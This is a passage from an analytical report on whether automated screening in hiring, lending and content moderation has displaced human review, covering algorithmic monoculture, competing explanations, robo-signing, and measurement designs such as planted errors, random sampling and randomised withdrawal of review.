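| With the same model | 1,200 | 400 |

Each employer's records would look the same in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would not reveal the difference. Someone would have to track applicants across employers to notice it.

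Bommasani and colleagues analyzed data on 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. The software rejected about 42% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent at that rate, only about 3% of these applicants would have been rejected all four times. The researchers did a more careful calculation using the actual rejection rate for each position. They still found that more people were rejected for every position they applied for than independent decisions would produce, however many positions that was.

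The software only made recommendations, and the researchers did not see what employers did with them. But the average position drew 2,404 applications, and the researchers think employers were very likely to reject anyone the software did not recommend.

The comparison data came from an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Some of those companies probably used screening software too, but not all from the same vendor.

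This comparison has a weakness. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ, and employers who decide separately will still all reject weaker ones more often. Suppose four employers each reject 20% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones, and there are equal numbers of both. Calculating from the average rejection rate of 40% would suggest that about 2.6% of applicants are rejected by all four. The true figure is about 6.6%, even without shared software. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and they acknowledge that this affects the finding. Some of the excess could therefore come from software correctly rejecting the same unsuitable people.

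The researchers also estimated what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But applicants who stuck to the kinds of jobs that similar people had applied for would have needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent, so for most people the harm from similar models would be a longer search.

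*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions why getting past the software should matter apart from getting the job. It matters little for an applicant whom every recruiter would then reject, but it may be the only way for a suitable applicant with a mistaken score to reach someone who could notice the mistake.

Before employers shared software, they unintentionally gave wrongly rejected applicants a second chance. Their recruiters had different habits and knew different things, so the next employer might hire someone the first had overlooked, even though the first never learned of its mistake. If each of three employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable person, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will reject that person only 0.8% of the time. If they use the same model, all three will reject that person 20% of the time.

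This protection was never complete, since recruiters at different companies can share the same prejudices. The problem also occurs outside hiring and with older technology. Every bank that relies on SCHUFA credit scores could refuse a German borrower whose score is mistaken.

An employer could keep all its recruiters, commission an annual audit and switch to more accurate software, and a few suitable people might still find it harder to get hired anywhere because its competitors had bought the same product. More errors would then go uncorrected, although no organisation had reduced its human review. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random group of applicants past the software and see how they do, which would restore a second chance for some of the people it wrongly rejects.

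## Competing explanations for the decline of checks

When employers share hiring software, more mistakes can go uncorrected even if no employer has cut its human review. A rise in uncorrected mistakes therefore doesn't prove that anyone saved money on checks, and neither does a fall in the share of applications that people review. If recruiters used to read every application and now read only half, their employer may have cut half of its recruiters, or twice as many people may have applied.

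### The claim, premise by premise

The displacement claim is that checks shrank, that automating for efficiency was the cause, and that errors rose or went uncorrected. It also depends on the assumption that decisions were really being checked before automation.

That assumption is weakest in hiring, where a recruiter may have spent 31 seconds on a résumé or stopped reading after the first 50, and strongest in content moderation. Before the pandemic, YouTube's reviewers cleared millions of videos a quarter that its software had flagged, so they must have been examining the videos.

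Organisations accused of cutting checks can argue that they moved them to another stage. YouTube put extra resources into appeals when its reviewers went home, and Agarwal and colleagues say that Meta's staff moved from deciding cases to measuring errors. The clearest counterexample is the Chinese lender, where no loan officer reviewed any application for two and a half years.

The cause is the hardest part to establish, because whatever leads an organisation to automate may also reduce review directly, as the pandemic did at YouTube. The recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues gave several reasons for adopting generative AI, including large numbers of applications and orders from management. One said that using AI "to be more productive" would be a corporate goal for the next year. This is good evidence that efficiency was a motive, but the recruiters reported only marginal efficiency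 gains, so the motive may not have changed how much they reviewed.

One possible explanation is that the software makes fewer errors than people did. Lending is the best place to test this because lenders can see which loans default, and the software did better in the random split at the American car lender. But lenders can't see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid (the selective labels problem), so even in lending, only errors in approvals can be tested.

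### What each explanation predicts

The table sets cost-cutting beside six rival explanations and gives the pattern to expect if each one operated alone.

| Explanation | Number of reviewers | Human time per case | Errors | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting | Falls after the software arrives, even if volume is steady | Falls | Rise, or fewer get corrected | More succeed, or appealing gets harder |
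| Volume outgrew staff | Steady or rising | Falls even without software | Rise even without software | Rise with volume |
| Software became more accurate | Falls | Falls most where the software does best | Fall | A smaller share succeed |
| The rules changed | Falls only where the new rules remove work | Steady for the remaining cases | Change suddenly on the date of the new rules | Change suddenly on the same date |
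| Reviewers moved to later or harder cases | Steady | Falls for routine decisions, rises elsewhere | Fall in the cases that get more attention | Get more careful answers |
| Incentives or law had removed the reason to check | Low from the start | Low with or without software | High wherever someone else bears the loss | Little change |
| Review was already perfunctory | May fall | Was low and stays low | About the same | Succeed about as often as before |

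Human time per case falls in most of these rows, so we can't identify the cause from that figure alone. Staffing and the order of events are more useful.

### Ten recruiters and 5,000 applications

In a hypothetical example, ten recruiters each have ten hours to screen applications, or 6,000 minutes in total. Applications rise from 1,000 to 5,000 while the recruiters' hours stay fixed. The last row of the table shows a different employer, which still gets 1,000 applications but buys software and dismisses eight of its ten recruiters.

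| | Recruiters | Applications received | Applications read | Minutes per application read | Minutes per application received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 6 |
| After the rise, no software | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| After the rise, software rejects 4,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 1.2 |
| No rise, software rejects 800, eight recruiters dismissed | 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 6 | 1.2 |

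Average review time per application received falls by 80%, to 72 seconds, with or without software. Every applicant gets the same 72 seconds if the employer doesn't use software, but if it does, 1,000 applicants get six minutes each and the other 4,000 are not reviewed. The employer that dismissed its recruiters has the same average, although it cut its total review time from 100 hours to 20 and the other employer did not cut its hours.

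Whether the software helps suitable applicants depends on how many of them it wrongly rejects. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 applicants are suitable, and recruiters overlook 20% of suitable people when they have 72 seconds per application but 5% when they have six minutes. Without software, they have 72 seconds and overlook 60 suitable people. If the software wrongly rejects 10% of the suitable applicants, 30 are lost that way and recruiters overlook about 14 of the other 270, for a total of 44. The advantage disappears once the software wrongly rejects about 16%. An employer with many applications could therefore have a good reason to use software, but only if it knows roughly how many suitable people the software rejects.

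### How fast applications have grown

A fivefold rise in applications per recruiter is realistic. Royle (2026), in *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants*, cites a 412% increase reported by Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, but doesn't give the starting year.

In Britain, applications per graduate vacancy began rising long before generative AI. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) cites Institute of Student Employers figures of 140 applications per vacancy in 2025, up from 38 two decades earlier. *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) reports 86 in 2023 and 141 in 2026. The number had therefore more than doubled by 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Tyler blames a weak job market, less selective applicants and employers' efforts to attract a wider range of people, as well as AI. Some employers have responded with automated threshold scores.

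Employers that use Ashby, another recruitment software company, received 121 applications per hire in early 2021, 319 at the peak in late 2024 and 291 in early 2026, according to *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026). By then recruiters averaged 7.3 hires a quarter, which implies about 2,100 applications each. Skimming each one for 31 seconds would take about 18 hours a quarter, and reading each one for five minutes would take more than four working weeks. The average recruiter could still skim them all, so volume alone doesn't explain why an employer would leave applications completely unread. Volume is a better explanation at famous companies, which Greenhouse's chief executive says can get tens of thousands of applications for one opening.

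Staff cuts have added to recruiters' workload. Gem's *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report* (2026) found that recruiting teams were 14% smaller than in 2021 and that each recruiter handled 93% more applications. If teams had stayed the same size, each recruiter would still have handled about 66% more, so most of the increase came from the growth in applications. Hiring was about 30% below its earlier level. These employers therefore cut recruiters by less than they cut hiring, which one would not expect if software were replacing recruiters.

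European figures look more consistent with cost-cutting. Recruiting Headlines' *The Hire Standard* (2026), a notice for Greenhouse's benchmark report, says that between 2022 and 2025 applications rose 385%, employers cut recruiting teams by 57%, and monthly hires per recruiter rose 113%. The last two figures imply that hiring fell by only about 8%, far less than recruiting staff did. The notice is promotional and doesn't explain the cuts. Greenhouse, Ashby and Gem also all sell tools for handling large numbers of applicants, so they benefit if employers think the problem is severe.

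Growth in applications may now have stopped, which provides a test of whether volume caused the decline in review. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) reports that American applications stayed flat from January to August 2026. If time per application keeps falling while volume is flat, something else must be responsible.

### Applications written by AI

The best evidence that higher volume can reduce the share of applications reviewed, even without job cuts, comes from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for small online jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares coding jobs posted there before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Applications per job rose from about 29 to 63. The number that employers considered rose from about 12 to 17, but the share fell by about 14 percentage points. The paper estimates the number considered from clicks and the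 order in which applications appeared on the page.

These employers looked at more applications than before but still fell behind, which fits the volume explanation. The platform had been ranking applicants all along, so the employers were not replacing reviewers with software.

AI probably caused some of the growth, but it is hard to tell how much. About 14% of the later applications used the platform's own AI writing tool. Even if nobody would have sent those applications without the tool, they would account for only about 9 of the 34 extra applications per job. Other applicants will have used ChatGPT directly, which the researchers could not observe. According to Fortune (2025), applications on LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI tools.

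AI has also made each application less useful to read. Before ChatGPT, a noticeably better-tailored application on Freelancer.com improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less. By 2024, it helped only as much as asking for about $15 less. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where written applications contain no information about workers' ability, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

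This makes it hard to infer displacement from a rise in bad hires. Recruiters could spend as much time as before on each application and still choose worse people, because a polished letter no longer shows that the applicant made an effort. So far, though, worse hiring is only a prediction. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the launch of the same writing tool and found that the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. Employers gave more weight to workers' past ratings instead, and the study detected no change in overall hiring or in how many jobs workers completed.

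### Better software, new rules and reviewers who moved

If employers review less because their software has become more accurate, they should have evidence of its accuracy before they cut back. The car lender ran its random split, and Meta says it hands work to AI only after the AI has done better in tests. Such evidence is scarce in hiring. Axios (2026) reports that only 21% of recruiters in a survey were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified candidates. The other 79% may have had some confidence, and they might doubt human screeners just as much. Still, if employers had cut review because the software was accurate, more recruiters would probably be very confident in it.

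If a rule change caused a decline, the decline should start abruptly around the date of the change. Meta's removals fell after it relaxed its rules in January 2025, and appeals would have dropped as a result even if its reviewers had worked as before. In British hiring, the law that made it easier to automate rejections took effect in February 2026. It can't explain why so many employers were relying on software without realising it, because the ICO had finished speaking to them in January.

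Ashby's figures are good evidence that reviewers moved to later stages. The share of applicants who got an interview fell from 7–8% in 2021 to between 3.6% and 4.7% in 2026. Yet employers interviewed 52% more people for each technical hire and 36% more for each business hire, and total interview time per technical hire rose from 18 to 23.3 hours. This extra work per hire suggests that employers did not simply cut human effort.

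The extra effort didn't keep up with the number of applicants. If applications for technical jobs grew at the average rate, interview time per applicant fell from about nine minutes to five. The extra effort also went entirely to people who had already passed the screening. Perry points out that interviewed candidates have become more likely to get an offer, and takes this as a sign that the right people are getting through. The increase could also reflect the recovery in hiring since early 2023, and it doesn't measure how many of the right people never got an interview.

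If incentives explain the decline in checks, lenders should check less on any loan for which someone else bears the loss, whether or not they use software. Pandemic lending only partly fits this prediction, since lenders with the same government guarantee had very different rates of suspicious loans.

### Bank staff who signed without reading

Reviewers can also sign off without checking when no software is making the decision. Before a court lets a mortgage company foreclose and take a borrower's home, the company may have to file an affidavit stating what the borrower owes. The signer swears to personal knowledge of the facts. In 2010, several large American mortgage companies turned out to have been filing affidavits that their signers had not checked.

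The practice came to light because some borrowers contested their foreclosures, and that summer their cases led lawyers to question employees under oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*. "Robo-signing" came to mean having a few people sign huge numbers of affidavits. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* reports that one Bank of America manager signed 67,908 documents in two years, or about one every three and a half minutes of the working day if the manager did nothing else. Supervisors at Chase admitted they routinely certified documents without looking at the records behind them.

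Mortgage companies halted foreclosures across the country in September 2010, according to GAO's *Mortgage Foreclosures* (2011). The following month, Bank of America said it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits, according to the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG).

The Federal Reserve and three other regulators examined 14 mortgage companies that handled more than two-thirds of the market. Employees who signed foreclosure documents often had not checked them, and most of the companies had too few staff to do so. The busiest company handled more than 25,000 foreclosure actions in a month. The regulators blamed an emphasis on "speed and cost efficiency over quality and accuracy". They also found weak quality control at all 14 companies, so no second check revealed that signers had not reviewed the documents.

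This case supports one part of the displacement claim, that pressure to save time and money can reduce a check to a formality, but it also shows that this can happen without decision software. Volume mattered too, because foreclosures had been rising since 2007. It is less clear whether the surge led signers to stop reading the affidavits or whether they had never read them. Citi, for example, had no written procedure for signing documents until November 2009.

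The regulators found mostly small errors. The borrowers in the approximately 2,800 files they reviewed were seriously behind on their payments. Some affidavits gave the wrong amount, usually by less than $500, and nearly half of these mistakes went against the borrower. A few foreclosures should have stopped, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. Nominal review did limited damage here because the underlying decision was usually right, but a real check would have protected those few borrowers.

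The sample was too small to show how many foreclosures were wrongful, and the regulators had not reviewed full payment histories. A later settlement paid $3.9 billion in cash to 4.4 million homeowners, an average of less than $900 each. *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures* quotes the view that only a thorough review of the files could have shown whether the payments matched the harm.

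Software might have done better than the signers. A program can easily compare the amount on an affidavit with the amount in the loan records, and doing so would have caught many of the wrong figures. An employer or lender that automates this kind of comparison may end up with an actual check where it previously had only a signature.

### Which explanations fit together

Rising volume and cost-cutting can both contribute to the same decline in checks. The employer with 5,000 applications would need 50 recruiters, 40 more than it has, to keep giving each application six minutes. If it can afford to hire them but buys software instead, it saves money and each applicant gets less review, even though the total amount of review has not fallen. Defenders of the displacement claim would count this as displacement, and critics would not. The two sides could agree on every figure and still disagree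 about whether the employer owed each applicant the same attention as before.

Organizations are more likely to remove checks to save money when other people bear the consequences of mistakes, because they have less incentive to prevent them. High volume can also turn careful review into a formality, and replacing the reviewers with software then does little further harm. In that case it would be wrong to blame the software for the decline, even though the last reviewers left when it was introduced.

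Other explanations conflict when they concern the same check at the same organisation. If a check was already a formality, cost-cutting can't have made it worse. If reviewers moved to other cases, their total hours should not have fallen. If more accurate software reduced errors, the claim that errors rose must be false, although more errors could still go uncorrected if the organisation also made appeals harder.

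A change in the rules is compatible with the other explanations, but it makes them harder to test because the figures from before and after it count different things. Meta's new rules help explain why it removed fewer posts in 2025, but not why language models were handling half of the cases meant for human reviewers by June 2026. Better software or cost-cutting could explain that, though Meta denies that cutting costs was its main purpose. Both may be true, since a company can choose AI because it is cheaper and also find that it makes fewer mistakes. But if Meta's employees are right that it has become harder for users to reach a person after a mistake, cost-cutting explains that change better, because greater accuracy gives Meta no reason to make it.

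## Measurements that would settle the question

Staffing records can help explain why human review declined, but whether the decline mattered depends on how well reviewers were working and how many mistakes they missed, both of which an organisation can measure. The strongest test is an experiment that changes only the amount of human review.

### What reviewers do

Most of the information about review practice is in software logs, or would be if the organisation kept them.

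| Measure | How to get it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases opened | Log each time a reviewer opens a file | An unopened case had no human review |
| Time per case | Record the time from opening to decision | Very short times rule out careful reading |
| First judgement | Ask for the reviewer's view before showing the score | Whether the score changes minds, and for the better |
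| Override rate | Compare recommendations with final decisions | How often reviewers depart from the software |
| Share of overrides that were right | Have experts judge the same cases again | Whether reviewers' changes improve decisions |

Employers need to calculate these figures separately for acceptances and refusals. The ICO points out that a hiring manager may study one candidate's application and reject another with a click. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each of 100 shortlisted candidates and four seconds on each of the other 900. The manager has opened every application and spent an average of just over a minute on each, but 90% of the candidates got four seconds.

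Recording a reviewer's judgement before they see the software's answer is the least common of these measures and perhaps the most useful. Suppose a reviewer judges 200 cases unaided and disagrees with the software on 40. After seeing the software's answers, the reviewer changes 30 of those 40 judgements, 18 to the right answer and 12 to the wrong one. The software has helped slightly, adding six correct decisions overall. Without the first judgements, the employer would see only ten overrides and could not tell that the software had changed the reviewer's mind 30 times.

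Recording reviewers' first judgements as well as their final decisions would also help distinguish those who miss a mistake from those who feel unable to correct it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories of support from 2014 to 2019. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. The record would have been the same whether an adviser agreed with the system or disagreed but complied.

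### Planting known errors

A low override rate could mean that the software is rarely wrong or that reviewers rarely notice when it is. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers had followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement.

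The same ambiguity arises with an override rate of 2%:

| | Accurate system, attentive reviewer | Weaker system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes by the software | 20 | 100 |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Mistakes that remain | 0 | 80 |

The two columns differ in the cases the reviewers did not override. Re-checking the overrides would not help, because all 20 are right in both columns.

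An auditor can distinguish an attentive reviewer from an inattentive one by adding 50 cases with known answers and wrong software recommendations to each reviewer's queue. The attentive reviewer should catch nearly all of the errors. If the inattentive reviewer catches 10, the catch rate is 20%. The auditor can then estimate the number of real mistakes by assuming that the reviewer catches them at the same rate. If the reviewer corrected 20, the software made about 100, and about 80 remain.

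Fifty planted cases are enough to tell a poor reviewer from a good one, but too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 10 of the 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, which puts the number of real mistakes between about 60 and 180. This estimate also assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. A reviewer might catch every planted CV with a missing degree but miss a good candidate whom the software marked down for an unusual job title.

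The queue also needs planted cases in which the software is right, because otherwise a reviewer who overrode every decision would get a perfect score. The planted mistakes should include both wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances, and the auditor must remove every planted case before it affects a real vacancy, loan or account.

Airport security already tests screeners with planted cases. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. This also keeps screeners alert, which is good for security but makes it harder to measure how well they normally perform. Planting 50 mistakes among 1,000 cases that already contain 20 raises the share with a mistake from 2% to nearly 7%, and people may look harder when there is more to find. Spreading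 the planted cases over several months would reduce this effect.

The planted-error test is most informative when an organisation repeats it as conditions change. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors at 50 cases a day but only 20% at 150, the heavier workload has made their review much less effective, even if the organisation has dismissed no one. If they catch 20% at both workloads, their review was already largely nominal at 50 cases a day.

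### Appeals and random samples

Planted errors test the reviewer, while appeals and random samples test the decisions. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications. Applicants appeal against 2% of the refusals, and the lender overturns half of those, which reveals 100 errors. Experts then re-examine a random sample of 400 refusals and find that 24 of them, or 6%, were wrong. That implies about 600 errors in total. The margin of error is

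1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

so the true number is probably between 370 and 830. Even the lower figure is more than three times what the appeals revealed.

Appeals alone cannot show how many refusals were wrong, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case, and most people with a good case do not appeal. If 600 of 10,000 refusals were wrong, and 100 of the 200 people who appealed had been wrongly refused, the other 500 wrongful refusals would be among the 9,800 people who did not appeal, or about 5% of that group. The overall error rate would be 6%, not the 50% of appeals that were justified or the 1% of all refusals that those appeals represent.

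Some people don't appeal because they know the refusal was right. Others may have found another job or loan, may doubt that anyone will listen, or may not have the time. The EDPS adds that people don't always know an automated system made the decision. A rejected candidate who assumes a recruiter read the application and preferred someone else has little reason to complain.

The share of appeals that succeed in content moderation is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to contest. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users have appealed internally since the Digital Services Act began to apply, or about 50 million decisions. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's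 *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

A random sample avoids that problem, but its accuracy depends on the people who check it. If they find all 600 wrongful refusals but also mistakenly object to 3% of the correct ones, the measured error rate will be nearly 9% instead of 6%. It helps to add a second checker and a tiebreaker, as Meta does when it measures precision. Checkers should also judge each case before learning what the software decided, or they may defer to it.

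A lender can make its checking more efficient by sampling some kinds of cases more heavily, provided it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 refusals were clear-cut and 1,000 were close to the cut-off. Experts check 200 of each and find 4 mistakes among the clear-cut cases and 60 among the close ones. The estimated number of mistakes is 2% of 9,000 plus 30% of 1,000, or 480, which is 4.8% of all refusals. Averaging the 400 checks without correction would give an error rate of 16%, more than three times as high. This is why it matters that the ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and target accuracy, as set out in *Human review*, part of its guidance for auditors.

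Sampling estimates how many mistakes a system makes, but it allows only a few of them to be corrected. The lender in the first example would learn that it had wrongly refused about 600 people, but it could identify only 24 of them, plus the 100 who appealed successfully.

### Finding errors among the refused

An expert who rereads a refused loan application can find that the lender misread a payslip, but cannot tell whether the applicant would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, and the most direct remedy is to accept a small random share of the people the system would otherwise refuse.

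A lender with 10,000 refusals could choose 200 at random, lend to them on its usual terms and count how many repay. If 60 do, about 30% of everyone it refused would probably have repaid, give or take 6 percentage points. The lender would bear the losses on the other 140 loans. Smaller loans would reduce those losses but would be a weaker test, since someone who can repay €200 may not be able to repay €2,000.

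Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. About 66% of those borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had accepted normally. The 66% covers a cross-section of all applicants, including those Monedo would normally have accepted. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If that was also true here, roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind, and between a sixth and a quarter would not.

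The random loans also showed that testing a model only on accepted borrowers is misleading. A common measure of a credit model is how often it ranks a bad borrower as riskier than a good one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Tests on accepted borrowers were off by about 0.12 on this scale. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to about 0.01 by including refused applicants and repeatedly filling in their outcomes according to each applicant's estimated chance of default. Lenders could use this cheaper method without approving anyone at random, though the researchers needed the random loans to confirm that it worked. Monedo's approvals were also fully automated, and in simulations the method became less accurate when people overrode the software based on information missing from the data.

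Random acceptance can test human decisions too. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes an experiment in which a South African lender had its loan officers sort the new applicants they would normally refuse into hopeless and marginal cases. The officers then received computer-generated instructions to approve a random selection of the 787 marginal applicants. They had a financial incentive to avoid risk and followed only 53% of these instructions.

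The extra loans seem to have been profitable, though less so than the lender's ordinary ones. The researchers also found out what happened to the applicants, which lenders' own records cannot show. Six to twelve months later, those the computer had chosen for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, even though the loans cost about 200% a year. They also reported more stress and depression.

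The officers approved only some of the people the computer chose for approval, so Karlan and Zinman compared everyone it chose with everyone it didn't. If they had counted only the people who received loans, the results could have looked better because the officers had picked the best applicants. The experiment left out 705 hopeless cases, so it measured wrongful refusals only among borderline applicants.

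In hiring, an employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom its software had rejected. This would take about an hour per person and show whether the employer's own interviewers would have wanted them. The employer would have to hire some of them to find out how well they did the job. The exploratory model that Li and colleagues designed serves a similar purpose, but it doesn't choose candidates at random. It adds a bonus to a candidate's score for being unlike the people the firm has interviewed before, so it gathers information about neglected groups but doesn't produce an unbiased error rate.

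A cheaper remedy uses differences that already exist between reviewers. It requires the organisation to assign cases at random, so that strict and lenient reviewers receive similar applicants. In this example, each of two underwriters gets 1,000 applications:

| | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict underwriter | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Lenient underwriter | 600 | 45 | 555 |
| Difference | 100 | 20 | 80 |

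The strict underwriter has probably refused about 80 people who would have repaid, assuming the lenient underwriter would approve everyone the strict one would, plus some others. The estimate does not cover the 400 applicants whom both would refuse.

*The Selective Labels Problem*, which examines judges' bail decisions, describes a method called contraction that uses such differences to compare people with software. In the lending example, the software would rank the lenient underwriter's 600 borrowers by predicted risk and drop the riskiest 100, leaving 500, the same number as the strict underwriter approved. If 15 of those 500 had defaulted, compared with 25 of the strict underwriter's, the software would have outperformed the strict underwriter at the same approval rate.

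Li and colleagues used differences in leniency between screeners to study hiring at the Fortune 500 firm, which assigned applicants to screeners at random. A screener at the 75th percentile for leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The applicants strict screeners chose for interview were no more likely to get hired than those lenient screeners chose, so strictness seems to have denied some applicants an interview without improving the shortlist. Among borderline applicants, those with high scores from the algorithm were more likely to get hired than those with low scores. But the firm interviewed fewer than 6% of applicants in the period the researchers tested, so even lenient screeners rejected most people. The comparison can't show how many of the people they rejected were suitable.

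*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when reviewers know things the records omit, the data yield only a range of possible values for some measures of error. A single estimate requires assuming that, among applicants with the same recorded details, acceptance does not depend on how they would have turned out, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. Randomly accepting some applicants who would otherwise be refused ensures that both assumptions hold.

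Automation can rule out the leniency method, which relies on some reviewers being more lenient than others. When a single system with one cut-off replaces 50 recruiters with different standards, there is no lenient reviewer left to learn from. The employer then has to deliberately add some randomness to its decisions, or it will be less able to learn about its wrongful refusals than it was before.

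### Withdrawing or restoring review at random

These methods measure errors, but they don't establish whether less human review caused them. For that, an organisation would have to vary the amount of review and keep everything else the same:

1. Fix the rules, the software and its cut-offs for the whole trial.
2. Assign each new case at random, either to the software alone or to the software followed by a human reviewer.
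3. Keep the reviewers' workload per case unchanged, so that those who remain don't gain extra time.
4. Handle appeals in the same way for both groups.
5. Draw random samples of accepted and refused cases from each group, and have experts label them without knowing which group they came from.
6. In hiring and lending, also accept a small random share of the refused applicants in each group.

The rules and cut-offs have to stay fixed because changing either would change the number of mistakes, whether or not people review the cases. The labellers must not know which group a case belongs to, since someone who knows that no person reviewed it may look harder for mistakes.

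Comparing two groups in the trial would also take more labelled cases than estimating a single rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 6% to 8% of refusals, the trial would need about 2,550 labelled refusals from each group. With 400 from each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points, larger than the 2-point rise. If the two groups refuse different numbers of people, the researchers should also compare wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications, because a group with a lower error rate among its refusals could still wrongly refuse more people if it refuses far more overall.

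| Result of withdrawing review | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Both types of error rise | Reviewers had been catching mistakes, and removing them did harm |
| Neither changes | This form of review had not been improving accuracy |
| Both fall | Reviewers had been making decisions worse |
| One rises and the other falls | The answer depends on which error costs more, and to whom |
| First decisions are as accurate, but more mistakes remain after appeals | The harm comes from losing the chance to correct mistakes |

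A trial that withdraws human review from some cases might find no change in outcomes either because the reviewers missed most errors or because the software made few. Planting errors in the cases still reviewed would help distinguish these explanations. If reviewers caught only 20% of the planted errors, the review was nominal, but if they caught 90%, the software probably made few mistakes of that kind. The finding would also apply only to the review as conducted. If reviewers had 30 seconds per case, giving them five minutes might have made a difference.

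Some organisations cannot randomise individual cases because reviewers work in teams, but they can withdraw review in stages. A platform with 12 language teams could end human review in two randomly chosen teams each month, until none had it after six months. Each month it would compare the teams that had lost human review with those that still had it. This would avoid mistaking the effect of an election or a wave of spam that hit every language at once for an effect of the change. However, 12 teams would give a much less precise estimate than thousands of randomly assigned posts.

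The same design can be used when restoring human review. The Chinese lender that brought back its loan officers in 2023 did so for every application, leaving no automated group for comparison. Bringing them back for a random half of applications would have shown what they added, without assumptions about how much people would have borrowed on the AI's terms. Restoring review is also easier to justify than withdrawing it, particularly where people have a legal right to a human decision.

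Researchers have carried out parts of this design. The American car lender randomly split its applications between underwriters and software, so its experiment did not test human review of the software's decisions. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in HR and lending. Some participants saw an AI's recommendations and others did not, and the researchers used one system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. These experiments tested whether people correct a biased system, but not how error rates change when an employer stops asking them to.

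For hiring, Li and colleagues say the ideal comparison would randomise whether a person, a standard model or an exploratory model screened each applicant, but they had only past records.

Even a perfect trial would test only today's software and reviewers, so it could not show whether errors rose when an organisation automated five years ago. To investigate that, experts could label a random mix of old cases from before and after the change, using the same rules and without seeing the dates. Changes in who applied or what people posted would still complicate the comparison. A trial also could not establish why an organisation cut its reviewers. Researchers would need budgets, internal messages and staffing figures from the time.

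### What platforms already report

Content moderation has the most public data on errors because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added common templates for these reports, and the first reports to use them cover the second half of 2025. The largest platforms report twice a year, and their figures for the first half of 2026 were due by the end of August, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

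Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures from the first set of reports. Besides precision, platforms have to report accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right) and recall (the share of violating posts that the system caught).

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
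| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and a system with Facebook's precision and recall removes 520 of them along with 22 permitted posts. It misses 480 violations but still judges 99.95% of posts correctly, which rounds to 100%. YouTube's figures are more extreme. Under the standard definitions, they imply that about 1.1% of the content it tested broke the rules and that its system caught almost none of the violations. A system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate.

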